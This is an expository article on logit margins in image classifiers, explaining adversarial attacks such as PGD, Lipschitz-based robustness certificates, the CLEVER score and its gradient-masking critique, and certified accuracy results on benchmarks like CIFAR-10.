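# Logit margins and adversarial robustness: what they measure and how far they explain attack success

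## Logits, margins and attacks on classifiers

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A small, deliberate change to the picture, often one a person would not notice, can make the classifier assign the wrong class. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) shows a picture that a classifier labels a panda before such a change and a bucket after it. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to withstand these changes.

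The logit margin is the gap between the classifier's score for one class and its highest score for any other. Calculating it takes very little computation. Researchers have used it to pick out fragile inputs, to design training methods, and to explain why some defences fail under stronger attacks.

### Scores, probabilities and loss

For an input $x$ and $K$ possible classes, the network computes $K$ raw scores $z_1(x), \dots, z_K(x)$. These are the logits, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest one. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

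$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}$$

The largest logit always gets the largest probability, so softmax never changes the prediction. Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is on an input whose true class is $y$, and the usual one is cross-entropy:

$$L(x,y) = -\log p_y(x) = \log \sum_j e^{z_j(x)} - z_y(x)$$

Cross-entropy is close to zero when the network gives the true class a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0. Training changes the network's weights to lower the cross-entropy, while most attacks keep the weights fixed and change the input to raise it.

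### Adversarial examples and how attacks look for them

An attacker who could change a picture without limit could replace it with a different one, so researchers cap the change at a perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$. They most often measure the change with the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, or 8 steps on a colour scale from 0 to 255. An adversarial example is an input within the budget that the classifier gets wrong. The budget is a convention, and Ding and colleagues point out that commonly used values do not always keep the change invisible.

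Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the attacker's task as an optimisation problem: among all permitted changes, find the one that makes the loss largest. The simplest attempt is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and takes one step of size $\epsilon$ along its sign. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps:

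$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x} L(x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the picture after $t$ steps and $\alpha$ is the step size. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so every pixel value with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by exactly $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then moves any value more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to the nearest permitted value. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a pixel value that moves the same way five times would end up 10/255 from where it began, but the projection holds it at 8/255. Attackers usually start from a random point inside the permitted region and often repeat the run from several such points. PGD was still the standard benchmark attack in 2025, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

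Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right after a given attack. Mądry and colleagues used PGD in training as well as in testing. They generated adversarial examples during training and taught the network to classify them correctly, which is called adversarial training. Their best CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 46% against the strongest attacks they tried. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, robust accuracy was over 89%.

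### Two definitions of the logit margin

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, compare the true class with its strongest rival:

$$m(x,y) = z_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} z_k(x)$$

This number is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) instead subtract the second-largest logit from the largest. Their version needs no label, so it can be used on new inputs after deployment. However, it is never negative, so it cannot show that a prediction is wrong.

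If a classifier outputs logits of 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is the true one, both definitions give a margin of 2. If the third class is the true one, the true-class margin is 1 − 5 = −4, while the top-two margin is still 2. The definitions agree on every input the classifier classifies correctly and can differ widely on the rest. From here on, "logit margin" without a qualifier means the true-class version.

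Some papers flip the sign of the margin. Ding and colleagues use the "logit margin loss", $\max_{k \neq y} z_k(x) - z_y(x)$, which equals $-m$, so lower is better. Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, use the same loss but call its absolute value the "logit margin". Readers of their results need to know the sign as well, because a large absolute value can belong to an input that the network gets badly wrong. For adversarially trained networks, Kanai and colleagues also measure the quantity on the attacked input rather than the original image.

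A margin between probabilities can never exceed 1, whereas a logit margin has no upper limit. For the logits 5, 3 and 1, the probability margin is about 0.75.

Cross-entropy and the logit margin are close relatives. Dividing through by the true class's term gives

$$L(x,y) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k \neq y} e^{-(z_y(x) - z_k(x))}\Big)$$

and since no rival is closer than the strongest one, the loss must lie between $\log(1 + e^{-m})$ and $\log(1 + (K-1)e^{-m})$. With ten classes and a margin of 2, that is anywhere from 0.13 to 0.80. At a margin of 20 both ends are below 0.00000002.

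### The input margin and the cost of computing it

What an attacker cares about is distance. The input margin is the size of the smallest change that alters the prediction:

$$d(x) = \min \left\{ \|\delta\| : \text{the prediction at } x + \delta \text{ differs from the prediction at } x \right\}$$

This is the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the top two logits tie. Xu and colleagues distinguish this input margin from the logit margin, which is a gap between the network's outputs, because "margin" alone can mean either. For a correctly classified image, an adversarial example exists within the budget when $d(x)$ is smaller than $\epsilon$.

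Computing $d(x)$ exactly is hard because networks are nonlinear. Most of the relevant proofs concern networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive values unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is a linear function and the nearest boundary point is easy to find, but $n$ units allow up to $2^n$ patterns.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that checking whether a ReLU network can produce outputs of a given kind from inputs in a given range is NP-complete. An efficient general method is therefore unlikely to exist, and none is known. The proof encodes 3-SAT, a classic hard problem that asks whether many logical clauses can all be satisfied at once, as a ReLU network. For inputs that are 0 or 1, the expression $1 - \max(0, 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$ computes "or", since it equals 1 if at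 least one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network has one such expression per clause and a final unit that adds them up, so the sum can reach the number of clauses only if all the clauses can be satisfied together. A lemma in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) extends the result to finding the worst permitted perturbation.

Approximating the minimum adversarial change is also hard. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of about $\ln n$ of the true minimum when changes are measured by their sum over all pixels.

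These results describe the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, wrote the question as an optimisation problem with on-off variables and handled a network with over 100,000 ReLUs, though their solver ran out of time on a few inputs. Difficulty depended heavily on training. Two MNIST networks with the same design and 4,804 ReLUs each took an average of 3.5 seconds and 136 seconds per image. The slower network had been adversarially trained, and about 546 of its units per image might switch state within the budget, compared with 121 in the other.

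Computing the input margin exactly is still infeasible for the large networks that people deploy, so researchers use attacks that search for the nearest boundary point. If an attack finds a misclassified input at distance $r$, the input margin is at most $r$. Computing the logit margin takes only one forward pass (a single run of the network on the input) and a subtraction.

### Multiplying every logit by ten

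Suppose someone takes a finished network and multiplies the weights and biases of its last layer by ten. Every logit is then ten times larger, on every input. For an input whose true class is the first, with the logits used above, the change looks like this:

| | Original network | Logits times ten |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 5, 3, 1 | 50, 30, 10 |
| Prediction | first class | first class |
| Logit margin | 2 | 20 |
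| Probability of the true class | 0.867 | 0.999999998 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.143 | 0.000000002 |
| Distance to the boundary | $d$ | $d$ |

The last row follows from the definitions. Multiplying all the logits by ten preserves their order, so the prediction stays the same at every point, including $x$ and $x + \delta$. The decision boundary and every distance to it are therefore unchanged, and the two networks have the same adversarial examples.

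In a linear classifier with two classes, the factor of ten cancels out. The input margin under the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the logit margin divided by the sum of the absolute differences between the two classes' weights, because that sum is the fastest rate at which a change to the pixels can shrink the logit margin. With a logit margin of 2 and a sum of 40, the input margin is 0.05. Rescaling multiplies both by ten, so the input margin is 20/400, which is still 0.05. A deep network has no single divisor of this kind because the rate at which its logits change varies across inputs, though a Lipschitz constant can bound that rate.

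A logit margin tells us how far an input is from the decision boundary only if we also know how steeply the logits change with the input. If one network has margins around 20 and another has margins around 2, we can't tell from the margins alone which is harder to fool. Xu and colleagues criticize training methods that use logit margins to decide which inputs are vulnerable, because a larger logit margin need not mean a larger input margin. Rescaling the logits is less of a problem when comparing inputs within a single network, because it doesn't change how their margins rank.

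Rescaling the logits changes the cross-entropy, and PGD uses the gradient of the cross-entropy to choose its steps. An attack may therefore succeed more often on one network than on another that has exactly the same adversarial examples.

### Whether an adversarial example exists, and whether the attack finds it

An attack succeeds when an adversarial example exists within the budget and the attack's search finds one. Whether one exists depends only on the classifier, the input and the budget. Whether the search finds one also depends on the loss, the step size, the number of steps and the starting point. A successful attack therefore proves that an adversarial example exists, while a failed attack shows only that this search did not find one.

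Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. A defence can therefore raise it either by moving the decision boundary away from the data or by making the attack's search fail while the boundary stays where it was. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, noted that later attacks had already broken over half of the defences in papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Kanai and colleagues warn that PGD often misses adversarial examples, and they recommend evaluating with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

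Mądry and colleagues had reason to be more confident in PGD. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that there might be isolated points with much higher loss that such searches would miss.

Exact methods can test this on small networks, because they settle for each image whether an adversarial example exists. Tjeng and colleagues did so for four MNIST networks of the same design, each trained for a different budget (here on a pixel scale from 0 to 1):

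| Budget | Wrong with no attack | Wrong after PGD | Wrong for some permitted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% |

Among the images that each network initially classified correctly, PGD missed about 11% of the vulnerable ones at the smallest budget and about 43% at the largest. At a budget of 0.4, relying on PGD would have given one network a robust accuracy of roughly 61%, when the true figure was 51%. The method used to train these networks does not use PGD. A network that Tjeng and colleagues trained on PGD examples at a budget of 0.1 showed a similar gap, 9.03% against 9.74%.

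Carlini and colleagues measured the shortfall as a distance. They used a very small MNIST network, with fewer than 100 hidden units, and an attack by Carlini and Wagner that looks for the nearest adversarial example instead of working within a fixed budget. When the exact solver finished, the distance to the attack's $\ell_\infty$ examples was on average within about 12% of the true minimum. They considered this a good result for gradient-based attacks, and the average supports that reading.

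It is also compatible with PGD missing many images. An attack that overshoots slightly will fail on the images whose nearest adversarial example lies just inside the budget, and Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD was far more likely to miss on such images. It is less clear whether a small overshoot could account for a miss rate of 43%, since the two groups used different attacks on different networks.

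Some errors are much larger than the average. In many instances, gradient descent had settled in a local minimum, and Carlini and colleagues found a true minimum 30% or 40% below the attack's best result. A small initial step towards the true nearest example was enough to correct the search, but random steps did not help much. Repeated failures of one attack from random starting points are therefore weak evidence that no adversarial example exists.

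## What can be proved from a logit margin

A proof can rule out adversarial examples near an input, which a failed attack cannot do. Such a proof needs two numbers, the logit margin and a limit on how fast the logits can change as the input changes. Dividing the margin by that limit gives a radius around the input within which no adversarial example exists. Throughout, $x$ is a correctly classified input.

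### Exact distances in a linear classifier

In a linear classifier, each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, $z_k(x) = w_k \cdot x + b_k$. The gap between the logits of the true class $y$ and another class $k$ is $g_k(x) = z_y(x) - z_k(x)$. The logit margin is the smallest of these gaps.

A change $\delta$ to the input changes the gap by $(w_y - w_k) \cdot \delta$. Hölder's inequality limits the size of that number to $\|w_y - w_k\|_q \, \|\delta\|_p$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The $q$ norm is the "dual" of the $p$ norm. The dual of $\ell_\infty$ is $\ell_1$, the sum of absolute values, and $\ell_2$ (ordinary Euclidean length) is its own dual. Some change always reaches the limit. Under $\ell_\infty$, it moves every pixel value by the same amount, each in the direction that shrinks the gap. The input margin is therefore exactly

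$$d(x) = \min_{k \neq y} \frac{g_k(x)}{\|w_y - w_k\|_q}$$

With more than two classes, the wrong class with the highest logit may not have the nearest decision boundary. Take the logits 5, 3 and 1 again, with the first class true, and suppose the differences between its weights and those of the second and third classes have dual norms of 40 and 100. The boundary with the second class is at a distance of 2/40 = 0.05, while the boundary with the third is at 4/100 = 0.04, so an attacker can reach the third class with a smaller perturbation even though it has the lowest logit.

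### The first-order estimate

For a neural network, the gradient of the gap can stand in for the weight difference. Close to $x$, the gap after a change $\delta$ is roughly $g_k(x) + \nabla g_k(x) \cdot \delta$, which suggests the estimate

$$d(x) \approx \min_{k \neq y} \frac{g_k(x)}{\|\nabla g_k(x)\|_q}$$

This estimate would be exact if the gradient were the same everywhere, but the gradient usually varies, and the estimate can then be badly wrong. Suppose an input $x$ has a logit margin of 1 and the gap's gradient there has a dual norm of 5. The estimated distance is 0.2, more than six times a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031). Now suppose the gap starts to fall at a rate of 100 once the input has moved by 0.01. The gap is still 0.95 there, but it reaches zero after a further 0.0095. An adversarial example therefore exists at a distance of 0.0195, well inside the budget, and it can't be detected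 from the gradient at $x$.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, reject the size of the gradient at the input as a measure of safety because a proof needs an upper bound on the gradient at every point the attacker could reach.

Another option is to keep the single gradient and add a limit on how quickly it changes. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, derive such a guarantee for networks that are twice differentiable (CLEVER is a robustness score described below). Under $\ell_2$, if the gap is $\gamma$, its gradient at $x$ has length $b$, and the matrix of second derivatives has norm at most $a$ throughout the region, then no change smaller than

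$$\frac{-b + \sqrt{b^2 + 2a\gamma}}{a}$$

can close the gap. With a gap of 2 and a gradient of 40, the first-order estimate is 0.05. If $a$ is 1,600, the guaranteed distance is only 0.031. The number $a$ still has to hold across the whole region, so this moves the difficulty from the gradient to the curvature. It also excludes ReLU networks, whose gradients jump.

### The Lipschitz guarantee, step by step

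Tsuzuku and colleagues start from a bound on the whole list of logits. A number $L$ is a Lipschitz constant for the network if

$$\|z(x+\delta) - z(x)\|_2 \leq L \, \|\delta\|_2$$

for every input and every change. They prove that a change $\delta$ can lower the logit margin by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|_2$. The margin can fall because the true logit falls, because the largest rival logit rises, or both, so the proof has to limit the two movements together.

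Let $j$ be the rival with the largest logit after the change. Before the change, the largest rival logit was at least $z_j(x)$, so the maximum rose by no more than $z_j$ did. This rise is therefore at most the largest change in any single rival logit.

Now call that largest change $a_2$ and the change in the true logit $a_1$. The margin falls by at most $|a_1| + |a_2|$. Both are components of the same vector of logit changes, whose length is at most $L\|\delta\|_2$, so $\sqrt{a_1^2 + a_2^2} \leq L\|\delta\|_2$. Under that limit the sum $|a_1| + |a_2|$ is greatest when the two are equal, and it then comes to $\sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|_2$. The prediction cannot change as long as this is smaller than the margin, so no adversarial example exists within a distance of

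$$\frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

The factor $\sqrt{2}$ is specific to the $\ell_2$ norm. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a systematic review (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026), proves a version for any $\ell_p$ norm with the factor $2^{1-1/p}$. For $\ell_\infty$ the factor is 2, because the true logit can fall by the full amount the Lipschitz bound allows while a rival logit rises by the same amount.

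Multiplying every logit by ten multiplies both $m$ and $L$ by ten, so the guaranteed radius, like the decision boundary, stays the same.

### Bounds for each class and for each gap

Kanai and colleagues give each logit its own constant, $L_k$, under the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Within a budget $\epsilon$, the true logit can fall by at most $L_y\epsilon$ and rival $k$ can rise by at most $L_k\epsilon$. They use the largest of the class constants, $L_{\hat{k}}$, for every rival, and call an input "potentially misclassified" if

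$$m(x) < (L_{\hat{k}} + L_y)\,\epsilon$$

Every other input is provably robust within the budget. Using the largest constant is safe but can understate robustness, because the class with the fastest-changing logit may be too far behind to overtake the predicted class.

Adding two constants wastes more when the two logits move together. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the true logit at a rate of 100 and a rival's at a rate of 90. The sum of the rates is 190, but the gap changes at a rate of only 10. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, avoid this by bounding the slope of each gap directly. If $G_k$ is a Lipschitz constant for $g_k$, the guaranteed radius is

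$$\min_{k \neq y} \frac{g_k(x)}{G_k}$$

The gap can be pictured as a curve that starts at height $g_k(x)$ and has to stay inside a double cone with slopes of $\pm G_k$, so it cannot reach zero before the lower edge of the cone does. For a linear classifier, the slope is constant and the formula becomes the exact distance given earlier.

Tsuzuku and colleagues use an intermediate version in their experiments. They bound everything before the last layer with one constant and multiply it by $\|w_y - w_k\|_2$, the distance between the two classes' weights in the last layer. This gives part of the improvement, because weights that the two classes share cancel out.

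### When the smaller margin has the stronger guarantee

Take two inputs and a budget of 8/255, with a single bound on the slope of every gap for each input:

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 4 | 1 |
| Bound on the slope of the logit gap | 200 | 20 |
| Guaranteed radius | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Most the margin can fall within 8/255 | 6.3 | 0.63 |
| Proved robust at 8/255 | no | yes |

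Input B has a quarter of input A's margin, but its guaranteed radius is two and a half times as large. After the worst permitted change, B's margin is still at least 0.37. For input A, the calculation does not show whether there is an adversarial example between its guaranteed radius of 0.02 and the budget of 0.031.

A reversal like this can occur only when the slope bounds differ between the inputs, either because the bounds are for different networks or because each covers only the neighbourhood of one input. If a single global bound applies to every logit gap at every input of one network, the guaranteed radius is the margin divided by a fixed number, so a larger margin always gives a larger guaranteed radius. The input with the larger margin can still be closer to the decision boundary.

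### Sufficient, but not necessary

Kanai and colleagues prove that an input is robust if its logit margin is large enough relative to the Lipschitz constants. They write that their result indicates that large logit margins or small Lipschitz constants are "necessary for the robustness", but it shows only that such a margin is sufficient, and some robust inputs don't have one.

A one-pixel classifier with two classes is enough to show it. Let the pixel value run from 0 to 1, let the image be $x = 0.5$, and let the gap between the true class and its rival be

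$$g(x) = 0.1 + 100\,|x - 0.5|$$

A small ReLU network can compute this, since $|u| = \max(0,u) + \max(0,-u)$. The logit margin at the image is 0.1 and the gap's Lipschitz constant is 100, so the guarantee covers changes of up to 0.001. But the gap is at least 0.1 everywhere, so no change of any size alters the prediction. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast the gap can rise as well as how fast it can fall, and here it is large only because the gap rises steeply away from the image. Restricting the bound to a small neighbourhood doesn't help, because the slope is already 100 right next to the image.

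This kind of certificate requires a large margin relative to the constants, but robustness itself may not. Luo and colleagues blur this distinction when they write that the margin "must be at least" $\sqrt{2}\,c\,L$ for a guaranteed radius $c$. In a two-class linear classifier, the condition is also necessary for robustness if $L$ is replaced by the exact slope of the gap.

The difference matters when counting potentially misclassified inputs. With true Lipschitz constants, the count could only overstate the number of vulnerable inputs. Kanai and colleagues found the constants too hard to compute, so they used the gradient norms at each data point instead. A gradient norm at one point cannot exceed the Lipschitz constant, so every input they flag is potentially misclassified, but they can miss others. Because flagged inputs may be robust and unflagged ones may be vulnerable, the count is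 neither an upper nor a lower bound on the number of vulnerable inputs. They report that high counts correlated with low accuracy against AutoAttack across training methods, but this does not guarantee that a method with a high count is less robust.

### Bounding the slope of a whole network

On a convex region, the smallest valid Lipschitz constant for a differentiable gap is the largest dual norm of its gradient in that region, a maximum that is hard to find. Weng and colleagues extend this result to ReLU networks by using one-sided slopes in every direction.

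It takes less computation to bound each layer's Lipschitz constant separately and multiply the results. A ReLU never stretches a change, so its constant is 1, and the $\ell_2$ constant of a linear layer is the most it can stretch any vector. The product is a valid bound for the whole network, but it assumes that the direction each layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies its first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second unchanged, and the next layer does the reverse. The product of their constants is 100, although no input change grows by more than a factor of 10. This error compounds over many layers, and Luo and colleagues describe such bounds as typically loose.

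Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how loose. For an ordinarily trained convolutional network, the median radius they could guarantee was 0.012 in $\ell_2$ distance on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. An attack called DeepFool, which looks for a nearby boundary point, needed a median change of 0.97, about 80 times as much. They split the shortfall into three factors:

| Source of the shortfall | Ordinary training | Lipschitz-margin training |
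|---|---|---|
| Layer-by-layer bound instead of the true global constant | 39.9 | 1.42 |
| Global constant instead of a local one | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Local guarantee compared with the attack's distance | 1.82 | 1.15 |

Nearly all of the slack in the ordinary network came from multiplying the layers' bounds together. They estimated the true constants from the largest gradients they could find. These estimates can be too low but not too high, so the factor of 39.9 may overstate how much slack the layer bound added. The factor of 1.82 means that even an exact local constant would have left the guarantee well short of the attack's distance.

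The last column comes from the training method named in their paper's title. Before computing the training loss, they add $\sqrt{2}\,c\,L$ to every logit except the true one, where $c$ is a radius that the user picks. The network then gets a low loss only if the true logit leads by more than that amount, which it can achieve by widening the margin or lowering $L$. If $c$ is very large, the best solution is a constant function, which is perfectly robust but useless as a classifier.

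The median guaranteed radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02, which is more than the 0.97 at which DeepFool typically fooled the ordinary network. A failing attack cannot explain this result, because 1.02 is a proved distance. The training therefore moved the boundary away from typical images.

The gain is smaller under $\ell_\infty$. Changing all 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 picture by $\epsilon$ gives an $\ell_2$ change of $28\epsilon$, so an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.02 guarantees robustness only to changes of 0.036 per pixel. Tsuzuku and colleagues acknowledge that Kolter and Wong had proved robustness to 0.1 per pixel for over 94% of examples, using the same network and a method that needs far more computation.

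Larger networks were harder still to certify. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, a 16-layer network trained for Lipschitz margins had a guaranteed $\ell_2$ radius above 0.029 for just over half of the test images. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels in colour, or 3,072 values, so covering every change of up to 8/255 per value would take an $\ell_2$ radius of about 1.74. Against an attack with $\ell_2$ changes of 0.5, the same network kept 55% accuracy, compared with 21% for one trained with ordinary weight decay. The attack used 100 steps and no random restarts, so the 55% may overstate the network's robustness. For many of these images, the attack's changes were more than ten times as large as the guaranteed radius.

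### Estimating the slope by sampling

Since the layer product is so loose, Weng and colleagues looked only at the neighbourhood of each image. If each $G_k$ is valid within a distance $R$ of the image, the guaranteed radius is the smallest of $R$ and the ratios $g_k(x)/G_k$ for all rivals $k$. The radius is capped at $R$ because the bounds may not hold farther from the image. If the slope bound of 20 for input B held only within 0.02 of the image, the guaranteed radius would shrink from 0.05 to 0.02.

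CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) estimates the local slope by sampling. It draws many random points around the image, in batches, and computes the gradient norm of the gap at each. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution, which models maxima with a finite upper limit, to the largest norm from each batch. The fitted upper limit serves as the slope, and the score is the gap divided by it. CLEVER needs only gradients, so it works on networks far too large for exact methods.

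Its scores look plausible next to attack results. A valid lower bound has to be below the distance that any successful attack needs. Weng and colleagues later scored a 121-layer network on 100 images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and the average scores were below the average distances for Carlini and Wagner's attack. For the class in second place, the average score was 0.142 and the average attack distance was 0.206. For the least likely class, the figures were 0.447 and 0.661.

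That is a weak test, though, because the attack can overestimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Here the CLEVER scores were about 31% below the attack's distances. An error of 40%, like some that Carlini, Katz and colleagues found on a very small network, would put the true distance below the CLEVER score.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample is an ordinary, vulnerable network with an added step that rounds each pixel value to one of 255 levels. The rounded image looks the same, and the network is about as easy to fool. But the gradient of the rounding step is zero almost everywhere, so every sampled gradient is zero. CLEVER's estimate is then the one it would give for a constant function, which makes the network appear highly robust.

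CLEVER is meant only for functions that have a Lipschitz constant, and a staircase function has none. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep ramp. The new function has a very large Lipschitz constant, so a guarantee computed from the true constant would correctly be tiny. Sampling misses this constant because the ramps can be made so narrow that random points almost never land on one.

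He also pointed out that because computers round every number, a unit with a smooth S-shaped output can saturate until its gradient rounds to exactly zero, which has the same effect as the staircase. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user with a good score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed. Goodfellow calls all of these cases gradient masking, which defenders can cause without meaning to.

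Weng and colleagues replied that CLEVER is a tool for designers who know what is in their own network. A designer who has added a rounding step can apply it when computing the logits and ignore it when computing the gradient, because its output is close to its input. They tried this on the ImageNet network with two transformations that block gradients, reducing each colour channel from 8 to 3 bits and JPEG compression. For the second-place class, the score fell from 0.142 to 0.102 with bit reduction and to 0.115 with JPEG compression. They added that CLEVER works on logits, so it avoids saturation in the softmax, and that its random sampling is likely to escape small flat patches around an image.

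The reply works for masking that the designer knows about, but Goodfellow had already allowed for that case and was objecting to failures that nobody notices. The reply also doesn't solve the basic problem with sampling. The sample may miss the steepest point in the region, and the fitted curve may not correct for this. CLEVER can be a useful estimate for an undefended network, but it cannot certify one, and Luo and colleagues still describe it in those terms in 2026.

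### How tight certificates are now

Integer programming can compute exact local Lipschitz constants for ReLU networks, but according to Luo and colleagues, only for small ones. Other methods work on larger networks and give tighter bounds than the layer product, for example by accounting for how the layers' directions line up. The review lists the trade-off between tight bounds and large networks as an open challenge.

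There are two successful ways around it. One is to build the network so that its Lipschitz constant is 1 by design. If that holds under $\ell_\infty$, the guaranteed radius is half the logit margin, so a margin of 16/255 is enough to prove robustness at 8/255.

The other approach bounds the logit gaps over the permitted region directly, without Lipschitz constants. In interval bound propagation, the verifier starts with the lowest and highest value each pixel may take and computes a range for every unit, layer by layer. If the lower bound on the true class's logit is above the upper bound on every other class's logit, the input is robust. The ranges are usually too wide to show this, so current verifiers use tighter bounds and split the problem into cases until they reach an answer or run out of time. They bound the smallest logit margin anywhere in the region, and its sign determines whether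 an adversarial example exists there.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compare the two approaches. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust, so it is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. Their own method had the best result among ReLU networks in all of these settings. SortNet is a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1:

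| Data and $\ell_\infty$ budget | Best ReLU network, certified | SortNet, certified |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.98% | 93.40% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 65.08% | 56.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.84% | 40.39% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 28.19% | 18.18% |

The network with the built-in constant leads only on CIFAR-10 at the larger budget. At that budget, each approach proves robustness for fewer than half of the images, and each network classifies only about 54% of unaltered images correctly.

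How close a certificate comes to the truth depends heavily on training. The ReLU method of Melis and colleagues trains a network on interval bounds while also teaching it to imitate an adversarially trained "teacher" of the same design. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the results for the two were:

| | Adversarially trained teacher | Network trained for certification |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 73.55% | 53.69% |
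| Accuracy after AutoAttack | 41.99% | 36.69% |
| Certified accuracy | about 0% | 35.84% |

The true robust accuracy of the network trained for certification is between 35.84% and 36.69%, a range of less than one percentage point. For the teacher, the attack and the verifier give a range of about 0% to 42%. Melis and colleagues based the 0% on only ten images, none of which the verifier proved robust within 1,000 seconds each. If the verifier could prove 10% of all images robust in that time, it would still fail on ten in a row about a third of the time. Its failure doesn't show that the teacher is the more fragile network, and AutoAttack succeeded against the teacher less often. The tight certificate came with a loss of almost 20 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images.

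## How the size of the margin affects a gradient-based attack

Gradient-based attacks need only the gradient of the loss at the current point, not a bound on how fast the logits can change. When the loss is cross-entropy, the logit margin affects both the length and the direction of that gradient.

### The gradient as a weighted sum

The derivative of $\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$ with respect to one logit $z_k$ is $e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is the probability $p_k$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the pixels is

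$$\nabla_x L = \sum_j p_j \nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y$$

The probabilities add up to 1, so the last term equals $\sum_j p_j \nabla_x z_y$. Subtracting it inside the sum cancels the true class's own term and leaves

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k \, \nabla_x (z_k - z_y)$$

Each term points in the direction that most quickly raises one wrong class's logit relative to the true class's, and its weight is the probability of that wrong class. The weights add up to $1 - p_y$. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) use this sum in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* to work out when rounding errors spoil an attack.

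### Large margins and vanishing gradients

Suppose there are ten classes and the nine wrong logits are equal. With a logit margin of $m$, the total weight is

$$1 - p_y = \frac{9e^{-m}}{1 + 9e^{-m}}$$

| Logit margin | Total weight in the gradient |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.057 |
| 10 | 0.0004 |
| 20 | 0.00000002 |

PGD under the $\ell_\infty$ norm uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a small gradient is not a problem unless entries round to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so a pixel value does not change when its entry rounds to zero. If every entry rounds to zero, the attack stays at its starting point.

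Networks usually run in single precision, which stores about seven significant digits. Just below 1, the numbers it can store are about 0.00000006 apart, so in this example the true class's probability rounds to exactly 1 at any margin above about 19.5, including a margin of 20. In half precision, which some researchers use to save time, the threshold is about 10.5.

The computed gradient is usually not zero yet at that point, but it can already be wrong. Software computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit, which is $p_k$ for a wrong class and $p_y - 1$ for the true class. At a margin of 20 in single precision, $p_y - 1$ rounds to exactly zero, while each wrong class still has a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, which single precision can store. An attack that follows this gradient therefore tries to raise the wrong logits but not to lower the true one.

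When the true class's term is missing from the gradient, PGD can step in the wrong direction. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the true logit at a rate of 100 and all nine wrong logits at a rate of 90. PGD should darken the pixel, because the true logit would then fall faster than the others. Without the true class's term, the computed gradient is positive, so PGD brightens the pixel and increases the margin.

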